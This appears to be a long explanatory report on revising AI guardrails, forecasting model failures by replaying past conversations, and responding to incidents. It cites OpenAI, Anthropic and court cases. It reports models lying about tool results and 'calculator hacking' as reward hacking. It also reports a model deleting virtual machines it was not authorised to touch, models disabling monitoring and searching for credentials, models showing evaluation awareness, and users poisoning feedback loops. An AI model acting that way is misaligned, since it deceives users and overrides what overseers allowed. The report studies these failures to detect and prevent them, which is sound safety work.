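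A two-day limited release is long enough to find a gross fault but not a subtle one. A bank with 1 million conversations a month would put about 3,300 of them through a 5 percent release in two days. If the new list doubled the share of conversations with a false block from 0.05 to 0.1 percent, the expected number would rise from about 1.7 to 3.3. The bank could not distinguish that increase from chance, even by reading every conversation. For rare errors, it has to rely more on its stored tests and run the limited release for longer.

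Rollback should be fast because Uber distributes each list as a configuration file, separately from the software that runs the model. If a release goes wrong, the company stops it and restores the previous list. Replacing a whole model can take longer, as when OpenAI took a day to return to the earlier GPT-4o. But the old list would again block customers with stolen cards, so the bank should send those conversations to an employee while it prepares another draft.

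### Uber's results in production

Every customer waits for the guardrail, so Uber requires at least 90 percent of guardrail calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. In tests on a single processor with up to 50 requests a second, 90 percent finished within about 61 milliseconds. The slowest 1 percent took longer than 100 milliseconds at the higher loads. These times exclude time spent on the network and in the rest of the application.

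The speed requirement affects safety as well as convenience. In an earlier comparison, the model Uber chose let through 15 percent of a set of general attacks. A slower model let through 7 percent, but half of its calls took 150 milliseconds or more. It also blocked somewhat more legitimate messages, so Uber's choice is defensible.

Uber reports a false-block rate below 1 percent and a false-allow rate below 2 percent in production, across various agents, but gives no sample sizes. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 150 forbidden live messages with no misses to establish a false-allow rate below 2 percent for one agent, and more if there were any misses. Both rates are lower than on the benchmark, perhaps because ordinary users send easier messages than the researchers did.

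In production, the software rejects 2.1 percent of the guardrail's inputs for being too long before the model reads them. Pal and colleagues don't specify whether the agent then answers the customer without a guardrail check or refuses. If it refuses and most of these customers have legitimate requests, the actual false-block rate must be above 1 percent.

The evaluation covers single requests and final answers, not the steps in between. If the bank's assistant had only this guardrail, it could pay a wrongful refund before the guardrail blocked its final message. Uber plans to add checks on tool calls and whole conversations.

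### How the loop can go wrong

A guardrail trained on its own past verdicts can learn to repeat its mistakes. If the bank used last year's verdicts to label its training examples, the next version would learn to treat questions about stolen cards as forbidden. It would also score highly on tests that used the same labels.

Something similar happened on a larger scale with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a text is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers and shows that researchers used the service to label data, filter the text that language models learn from, and grade the finished models. Errors in the scores could therefore pass through every stage and raise a model's grade. To avoid this, the bank should keep some human labels that no guardrail influenced. Jigsaw also retrained the service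 without giving users versions that stayed the same. When other researchers rescored a well-known test set with a later version, 49 percent fewer prompts counted as toxic, and the ranking of 37 language models changed.

A revised guardrail can also overfit to recent complaints, which record many of the old version's failures but few of its successes. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training on such a collection, using a guardrail from the Chinese security company Sangfor and requests for help with gambling. When they added only examples that the old version had got wrong or was unsure about, the new one caught 89.9 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 8.8 percent of harmless ones. When they also included some easy examples, it caught 98.9 percent and wrongly blocked 1.5 percent. The bank should therefore also test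 its new sentence about stolen cards on ordinary messages that nobody has complained about.

People can also manipulate the feedback loop. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single ordinary user could change a model trained on ratings by getting it to produce chosen statements and then voting for them. The attack planted invented facts and false financial news, and made the model write less secure code. It targeted a language model's training, but a group of fraudsters could try something similar with appeals, flooding the bank with claims that the guardrail had blocked innocent questions about cards in the hope of a wider exception. The bank shouldn't treat a hundred similar appeals from new accounts as independent evidence. Uber limits how many examples can come from one source, and Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat, partly to make the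 loop harder to poison.

A repair to a guardrail can cause new errors. One of the rewrites at EPAM made the system unreliable on an unrelated message that it had previously classified correctly. The same rewrite improved the smallest of three models, made the middle one worse and had no measured effect on the largest. A deployer should therefore rerun its tests when it moves existing instructions to a new model.

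Small losses can also add up over several releases. Sangfor releases a new version only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Because each version is compared only with the one before it, six releases could lower a score by 30 points without breaking the rule. In practice, the score on the first threat fell only from 96.7 to 96.2 over the next five releases. A fixed minimum score for each threat would still be safer.

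### Revision without human approval

*Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, January 2026) automates the whole process. The system starts with 100 labelled conversations and writes its own guardrails as instructions to a language model. It later searches unlabelled conversations for cases that a general safety check flags but its guardrails miss. It generates attacks similar to those cases, rewrites the guardrails and keeps the new version if the F1 score hasn't fallen.

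In the test of this second stage, the system found 8 gaps, generated 24 attacks and made 5 updates. The F1 score rose from 86 to 93 percent. The first stage took 46 minutes and cost about $20, far less than a team of reviewers would cost.

The result is weaker evidence about live use. Broadhurst and colleagues simulated deployment with 100 conversations from an existing dataset. Their published algorithm scores the guardrails before and after the update on the same conversations it searched for gaps, so part of the gain may be overfitting. One small model, GPT-4o mini, also performed every step, including writing the guardrails, attacking them and judging the results, so a type of harm it doesn't recognise could go undetected throughout.

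The rule for accepting updates is also too weak for a bank. Suppose a guardrail catches 430 of 500 harmful messages and wrongly blocks 70 of 500 harmless ones, for an F1 score of 86 percent. An update that catches 490 but wrongly blocks 110 raises the score to 89 percent. The system would accept the update even though the false-block rate rises from 14 to 22 percent.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use a better rule for accepting updates. They add small probes to an existing safety classifier to estimate when its verdict is wrong and reverse it. When the estimates suggest that traffic has changed, the company labels new examples and updates the probes. It accepts the update only if neither missed harm nor false blocks on held-out examples have risen beyond the limit set for each. If no update passes within the labelling budget, someone has to retrain the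 classifier itself. Updating the probes was enough in 79 of 100 simulated changes in traffic.

Sangfor's system automates almost as much as Lattice, but people still confirm new threats and take over when the system fails. Ming and colleagues criticise Lattice for relying on a general safety check to find gaps, because an attack that gets past this check never enters the process. Sangfor also uses reports from customers, such as a bank that reported requests for help with gambling that the guardrail had let through. Confirming a threat and preparing examples takes about two hours, and a new version is ready in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process.

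Between April and June 2026, this system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language the models had little training data for, which went to human specialists after two failed attempts. The two hours of human work are a small part of the total, so removing them would save little time and would take away the main protection against poisoned reports. For a bank, full automation makes sense for finding errors and drafting repairs, but not for putting the repairs into force.

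### A feedback path that nobody built

Some companies have the opposite problem, in that people correct the system but their corrections are not used. The email system that Grynets and colleagues described in September 2026 drafts replies and can hold them for an employee's approval. The plan was to add employees' decisions to approve, edit or reject drafts to the test examples, but nobody implemented this, so the test set still contained only examples the developers had written by hand.

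The system's monitoring was unfinished too. The developers had written and tested code that put the system's records into a standard format, but they never connected that code to any of the three planned monitoring tools. Someone who read only the design documents could have concluded that the system had both monitoring and a feedback loop.

On 29 test drafts, the guardrail caught 11 of 16 violations and wrongly blocked 4 of 13 acceptable drafts. The developers had chosen many of the drafts to be difficult, so these figures don't predict its error rates on ordinary emails. The guardrail missed a card number with dots between the digits and mistook a 16-digit order reference for a card number. An employee could recognise either mistake in seconds, and each would make a good test example.

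The planned path would have captured only some of these errors. The guardrail checks a draft before an employee does, so employees could correct violations it missed but might never see a good draft it blocked. A bank that builds such a path should also send its reviewers a random sample of blocked drafts. The bank can check whether the path works by looking in the current tests for ten corrections that employees made last month.

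## Testing new models on past conversations

Uber tests a revised guardrail on stored messages before it affects any customer. A developer can test a whole model in a similar way by having it respond to conversations that people have already had with the previous model. OpenAI calls this Deployment Simulation and published its method and results in June 2026. The company can also use the simulation to forecast how often the new model will fail, then check that forecast against live traffic after the release.

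### From an old conversation to a forecast

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep the conversation up to that message and remove the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
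3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix the grader's instructions for each item on it.
5. Count the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
6. After the release, run the same grader on live traffic and compare the results.

To test a new model, a bank could reuse questions that customers have already asked its assistant. If a customer once asked whether small transfers abroad are free, the bank would keep the question, delete the answer and have the new model write a new one. The bank could then forecast a failure rate, such as 12 failures per 100,000 replies, and check it against live traffic. A benchmark score can't be checked this way because it isn't a forecast about live traffic. However, the same grader counts failures in the test and in live traffic, so the two rates can agree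 even if it misses many failures.

OpenAI's researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They tracked 20 kinds of failure for GPT-5.4. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts in March 2026, before the release, but replaced them in April after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until the day after the second registration. The GPT-5.4 test was therefore blind, but not all of the final forecasts were made before the release.

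### Large changes and small ones

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to fail. These tests cover only nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, the live rate of a given kind of forbidden content changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

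That is a clear advantage, though nine of the 13 cases came from the retrospective forecasts. In addition, three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties. No model produced any extremist content on those prompts, so they predicted no change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a 1.5-fold error would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The table shows three of the better and three of the worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

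| Failure | Live rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

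The first row best shows why the method is useful. Lying about tools was more than three times as common in the new model, and a company that had relied on the old model's record would have had no warning of the increase.

### The forecast of no change

The simplest alternative to the simulation is to predict that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. A company that already monitors live traffic can make this forecast without extra work, and the simulation was no more accurate overall.

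The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the live result. If p is the predicted rate and the grader finds K failures in N replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. A forecast of exactly zero would get an infinitely bad score if the failure ever occurred, so they calculated rates from past counts as (K + ½)/(N + 1).

The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66 percent of the time. The original March forecasts did no better on this test. Compared with the difficult prompts, the simulation scored better on 6 of 9 failures and had a better average. The corresponding probability was just under 5 percent, but the researchers don't treat this result as confirmation because they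 corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results.

This score gives common failures a lot of weight. The forecast for invented facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, but it hurt the simulation's score more than the forecast for calculator hacking, which was too low by a factor of 21. Even without calculator hacking, the simulation's average would have been very slightly behind.

OpenAI emphasises that the simulation did better than a forecast of no change on 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor on those failures, and nobody knows before the release which ones they will be. On the nine failures that changed less, the simulation did better on only three. A company should therefore publish both forecasts and treat a large predicted change as a reason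 to investigate rather than a measurement.

### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. For example, if a customer asks for the current fee on a transfer of 2,000 euros, the model might enter "2000 × 0.015" in the browser and present the answer as something it had looked up. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training in a way its developers did not intend.

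The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, their automatic search found it, so OpenAI could have discovered it in time by using the method. They knew of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the evidence is a single success, on a fairly common failure. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but 35.2 occurred. Anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared, when it had tripled.

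A forecast can go wrong because the simulated conditions differ from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these errors, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / live rate = (simulated rate on old messages / simulated rate on new messages) × (simulated rate on new messages / live rate).

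The first ratio measures the effect of different messages, and the second the effect of unrealistic conditions. These effects can partly cancel out. If the old messages raise the forecast to 1.5 times the live rate and the unrealistic conditions then halve it, the forecast will be 75 percent of the live rate and look fairly accurate.

Unrealistic simulation conditions caused most of the largest errors. With perfectly realistic conditions, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran the model through different software from the live product, a difference they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

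The choice of old conversations matters too. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers took conversations from long periods to get a broad sample, but concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better.

### Whether the model notices

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so the researchers measured evaluation awareness in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete conversation and labelled it as real use or a test. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and for thoughts about how somebody would grade or monitor it.

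| Measure for GPT-5.2 | Live traffic | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |
| Reasoning about being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |

The traditional tests were recognizable as tests because they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". Many of the live conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

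The first row shows only that GPT-5.2 can recognise these tests when asked, not that it considered whether it was being tested while it worked. The much lower figures in the other rows suggest that it often didn't. The simulation in the table also had GPT-5.2 continue its own old conversations. A new model has to continue conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the difference.

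### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent may call hundreds of tools to read files, change code or send requests over a network. The developer can't simply rerun an old task, because the files and websites have changed since then. Letting an untested model act on live systems is also unsafe, because the simulation could cause the harm it is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore has another language model make up the tools' responses. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They provided the simulating model with four aids:

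- The record of the original task, so that an identical tool call can get the same response. This also reproduces breakdowns such as a lost connection, which often lead agents to misbehave.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other tasks.
- Access to network services that lets it read but not change anything.

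To test the simulator's realism, the researchers gave GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5 percent when it had all four. Random guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so these figures might not hold for other tasks.

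A convincing simulation is useful only if models misbehave in it about as often as they do in real use. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's simulated failure rates matched its real ones roughly within the margin of error.

The simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, such as deleting data without permission or disabling monitoring. According to OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 models, monitoring of employees' actual use then showed increases of similar size. In one real case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped programs running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work.

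The simulation for GPT-6 Astra used 54,218 tasks. OpenAI reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. Its reasoning also showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models.

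Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags after the company excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Suspicion expressed in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but unexpressed suspicion might. The same system card warns that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its reasoning reveals. When GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to distinguish real endings from simulated ones, it picked Astra's simulated ending as the real one 42.6 percent of the time, so the simulation was good but sometimes recognisable.

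### Forecasts that nobody could check

OpenAI has used versions of the method in several system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned of significant biases. The GPT-5.6 card presents it with more confidence and gives specific forecasts, such as 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.6 Sol. It also predicts about 40 percent more forbidden sexual content than with GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies.

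OpenAI used a lenient statistical test for these predicted changes and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so up to about one in ten unchanged categories could appear to change by chance. OpenAI found no calculator hacking in the simulation. Given the GPT-5.4 forecast, a reader might reasonably wait for the live figures before concluding that the problem is gone.

OpenAI has already failed once to complete the last step of the procedure, comparing its forecasts with what happened. It changed its simulation too much after making the GPT-5.5 forecasts for a fair comparison, and it promised to make such checks a priority. In April, it estimated about 56 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.5. In the later simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 8.6, which did not differ significantly from GPT-5.5's rate in the same simulation, so most of the apparent improvement probably came from the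 change in measurement.

The GPT-5.6 card reports a median simulation error of 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. These figures come from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past traffic, so they leave out the error from changes in what people ask. A developer that improves its simulation should keep the old version running until it has checked that version's forecasts. Otherwise, upgrading can let it avoid accountability for a bad forecast, even unintentionally.

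### Rare failures and missing conversations

OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A bigger sample helps, and it mostly takes more computing power rather than more human work.

Finding a new kind of failure is harder than counting a known one. The researchers assumed that their search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. If so, 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations were enough to find, with 95 percent confidence, every new kind that occurred in at least 1 in 35,000 replies, provided there were no more than ten new kinds. Their search of GPT-5.4's live traffic found none. But calculator hacking is their only evidence that the search works, and the search could miss a subtler kind of deception even if it appeared hundreds of times.

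Old conversations can't contain requests that people will make only once the new model can fulfil them. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how a user might react to the new model over a long conversation. Simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but it could still matter for failures that develop slowly, such as emotional reliance.

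To protect privacy, the researchers used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying details first. They also excluded temporary chats and business customers' conversations. People who refuse permission may discuss different things, perhaps more sensitive ones, so the forecasts are least certain for them. OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details was causing responses to be wrongly flagged for invented facts.

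For technical reasons, the ChatGPT simulations also excluded conversations with attached files, so a model that often misread photographs of bank statements would do no worse in them. A bank that rents a model from OpenAI shouldn't rely on these forecasts for its own assistant. It could instead replay its own conversations through the new model, with its own instructions and guardrails and the fee table in effect at the time. It should first check that its customers' consent covers this, especially if the new model comes from a different company.

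### A public substitute

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's experiment because they don't have the conversations. The researchers therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations without identifying details.

Predictions based on WildChat were useful but imprecise. With 100,000 of its conversations, they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private data. In 63.9 percent of cases, they were right about which of two models would do better, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

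*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1, when tested on WildChat conversations, showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in live use. Conversations from 2023 can therefore expose a fault that first appeared in 2025. But the prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six failures most closely connected with agents as for the others. WildChat contains few long tasks, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

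Most outsiders also can't see a model's full reasoning. In the original study, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for one failure, concealing uncertainty. This makes sense, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

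A public collection of conversations does allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to label replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

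Surprisingly, ordinary chats and invented emergencies produce almost the same ranking. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may capture a general tendency to behave safely, or that common faults such as invented facts may largely determine Petri's overall scores. If the second explanation is right, the agreement reveals little about rare, serious misbehaviour. They also worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so another company's model would have been a better check.

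## What happens when monitoring finds a failure

Some failures get past every test and forecast. Once monitoring detects one, somebody with the power to act has to stop it, find the people it harmed and keep it from recurring. In 2025 Anthropic took a month to deploy a fix for a fault its tests had missed. In two pending court cases, people accuse OpenAI of detecting danger and doing too little about it.

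### From the alert to a new test

In the earlier example, the bank's assistant told customers that small transfers abroad were free. Suppose an employee notices this while reading a random sample of conversations and raises an alert.

| Step | What the bank does | Who needs authority |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alert | Compares the answers with the current fees | The employee on duty, who needs access to the logs |
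| Judge severity and spread | Estimates the cost to one customer and the number of customers | An incident lead, who can call in other teams |
| Contain the harm | Stops the assistant from answering fee questions | The employee on duty, without asking a manager |
| Preserve evidence | Copies the logs and settings, and suspends routine deletion | The incident lead, with the privacy officer |
| Tell those affected | Writes to the customers and refunds them | The head of complaints, who needs a budget |
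| Find the cause | Traces the answers to an out-of-date page | Engineers, who may need the model developer's help |
| Repair | Deletes the page and tests the change | The owner of the page, with a second person to approve the release |
| Add a test | Adds a question about the fee | The owner of the tests, who can block a release |

Some of these steps overlap. A rollback can overwrite the settings that caused a fault, so the employee should copy them before rolling back if that takes only seconds. If somebody is in danger, the employee should contain the failure first.

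The bank should estimate a failure's severity and spread separately. Quoting the wrong fee to 2,000 customers may cost more in total than leaking one customer's address, but the leak could put that customer in danger from a violent former partner. To measure spread, the bank should search its logs for every answer that used the old page, rather than count complaints.

Stopping the assistant should take less authority than restarting it. A mistaken stop interrupts service for an hour or so, but if an employee has to wake a manager first, the assistant may give hundreds more wrong answers. The bank should also check the new test by running it on the faulty version, because a test that the faulty version passes would not have caught the failure.

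### Ways to contain the harm

The speeds below are rough estimates for a company that has practised each measure.

| Measure | Speed | Side effects | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Minutes | Other answers may change, and the model may not follow the new wording | Wrong answers on one topic |
| Tighten a guardrail | Minutes to hours | More false blocks | Forbidden content that scores just below the threshold |
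| Disable a tool | Minutes | Employees have to do the work by hand | Wrong actions, such as refunds |
| Suspend an account | Minutes | An innocent user loses access, and a guilty one may open another account | Misuse by one person |
| Roll back | Minutes for a policy list, up to a day for a model | Old faults return and unrelated improvements disappear | Faults that began with a release |
| Shut everything down | Minutes | Every customer loses the service | Severe harm from an unknown cause |

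The bank doesn't need to know the cause to choose a first measure, but a wrong guess can waste time. Rolling back the model, for example, wouldn't fix an out-of-date fee page. Instructing the assistant to send all fee questions to an employee would work whatever the cause, if the model follows the instruction. The bank can also combine measures, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's instructions before rolling the model back.

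### How delay adds to the number affected

Time to detection runs from the moment a failure starts reaching users until someone in the organisation recognises it. Time to containment, as defined here, runs from that recognition until the failure stops reaching new users. Some companies start both clocks at the beginning of the failure, so their figures are not directly comparable. If a failure reaches r people an hour, the number affected is

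r × (time to detection + time to containment).

In this invented timeline, the bank's wrong fee reaches 25 customers an hour, day and night.

| Time | Event | Customers affected so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | An update loads the old fee page | 0 |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | A customer complains, and an employee files it as a billing dispute | 600 |
| Thursday, 9:00 | A reviewer finds the error in a random sample | 1,800 |
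| Thursday, 15:00 | The incident lead confirms it but has no right to remove the page | 1,950 |
| Friday, 9:00 | The owner of the page removes it | 2,400 |

Detection took 72 hours and containment took 24. If the employee had recognised the complaint on Tuesday as a sign of a fault and had been able to switch off fee answers within an hour, 625 customers would have received the wrong fee, about a quarter of the actual number. The bank would not have needed better software to do this.

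Delay does more harm as a failure spreads. If the update had reached 5 percent of customers on Monday and everyone on Tuesday, each hour of delay on Tuesday would have affected 20 times as many people as an hour on Monday.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models.

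| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and code had obvious errors | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most likely next token | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

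The routing error at first affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. The fix took until 16 September, six weeks after the error began, to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud service.

The share of requests also understates how many people had trouble. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some fared worse than others, because after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too.

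Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and releases to small groups, but none of these caught the faults in time. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss the damage. At first, the routing error affected so few requests that a spot check of 100 random requests would have had a 45 percent chance of including none of them. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

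Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. The reports were confusing because three faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect the increase to that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine.

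The reports were still essential. Specific examples helped engineers separate the faults, and complaints about Opus 3 led them to roll back the compiler change on that model, eight days after rolling it back on Haiku 3.5. A bank could use complaints faster if it recorded the time and software version of each one and displayed the complaints on the same timeline as its own releases.

The compiler bug also shows how a repair can go wrong. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem. Engineers removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed a deeper bug. Anthropic then switched to an exact method of choosing tokens, added tests for unexpected characters, and promised more sensitive tests to run continuously on the live systems.

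Anthropic told users about the problem on a public status page, and *Model output quality* (2025) collects those notices. That was reasonable for a fault that degraded answers unpredictably. A bank that knows which customers were quoted the wrong fee should write to them directly, since few people check a status page to see whether last week's advice was correct.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In Anthropic's case the tests missed the faults, but Matthew and Maria Raine allege that OpenAI's software detected their son's crisis and that the company did not intervene. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August.

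Edelson's *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers filed in San Francisco, alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. The number of flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The system allegedly gave a photograph of his preparations, which he sent on the day he died, a score of 0 percent for self-harm risk. According to the complaint, the system never stopped a conversation.

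If the figures are right, a simple alarm on each user's weekly number of flags could have alerted a human reviewer. Flags arriving at random at a steady average of 2.5 a week would have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so 20 in a week would be 11 standard deviations above the average. Such an alarm wouldn't have depended on the last photograph, which the classifier allegedly misjudged. It would also have gone off for some novelists and people recovering from a crisis, and OpenAI would have needed enough reviewers to tell them apart from users in danger.

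OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The company argued in its court filing that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers also argued that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively.

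The two accounts are partly compatible. ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and still given harmful answers in between, and recommending help does not bring anyone else into the conversation. The company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the family sued. It acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations and that classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It describes human review of conversations in which users plan to harm others, but trained responses, helplines and automatic blocking for self-harm.

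In the complaint, the family's lawyers cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 to argue that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a self-harm test with single prompts but 73.5 percent when the test used conversations of several turns. A test meant to catch a recurrence would therefore have to include long conversations. OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was developing tests that simulate them.

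OpenAI has also added ways to alert another person when a user may be in crisis. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which include alerts to parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar feature for adults, who can nominate someone for the company to alert. Trained staff review each case before an alert goes out, aiming to finish in under an hour, and the contact receives no transcript. The feature can't help people who never turn it on, and someone in a crisis may have nobody to nominate.

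By August 2026, no court had tested the allegations, and a San Francisco judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a court order, lists the Raine case among several to be handled jointly.

### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge attack

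On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company agrees that it detected a problem and that people reviewed it.

In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's decision not to alert the police (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the attacker's account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

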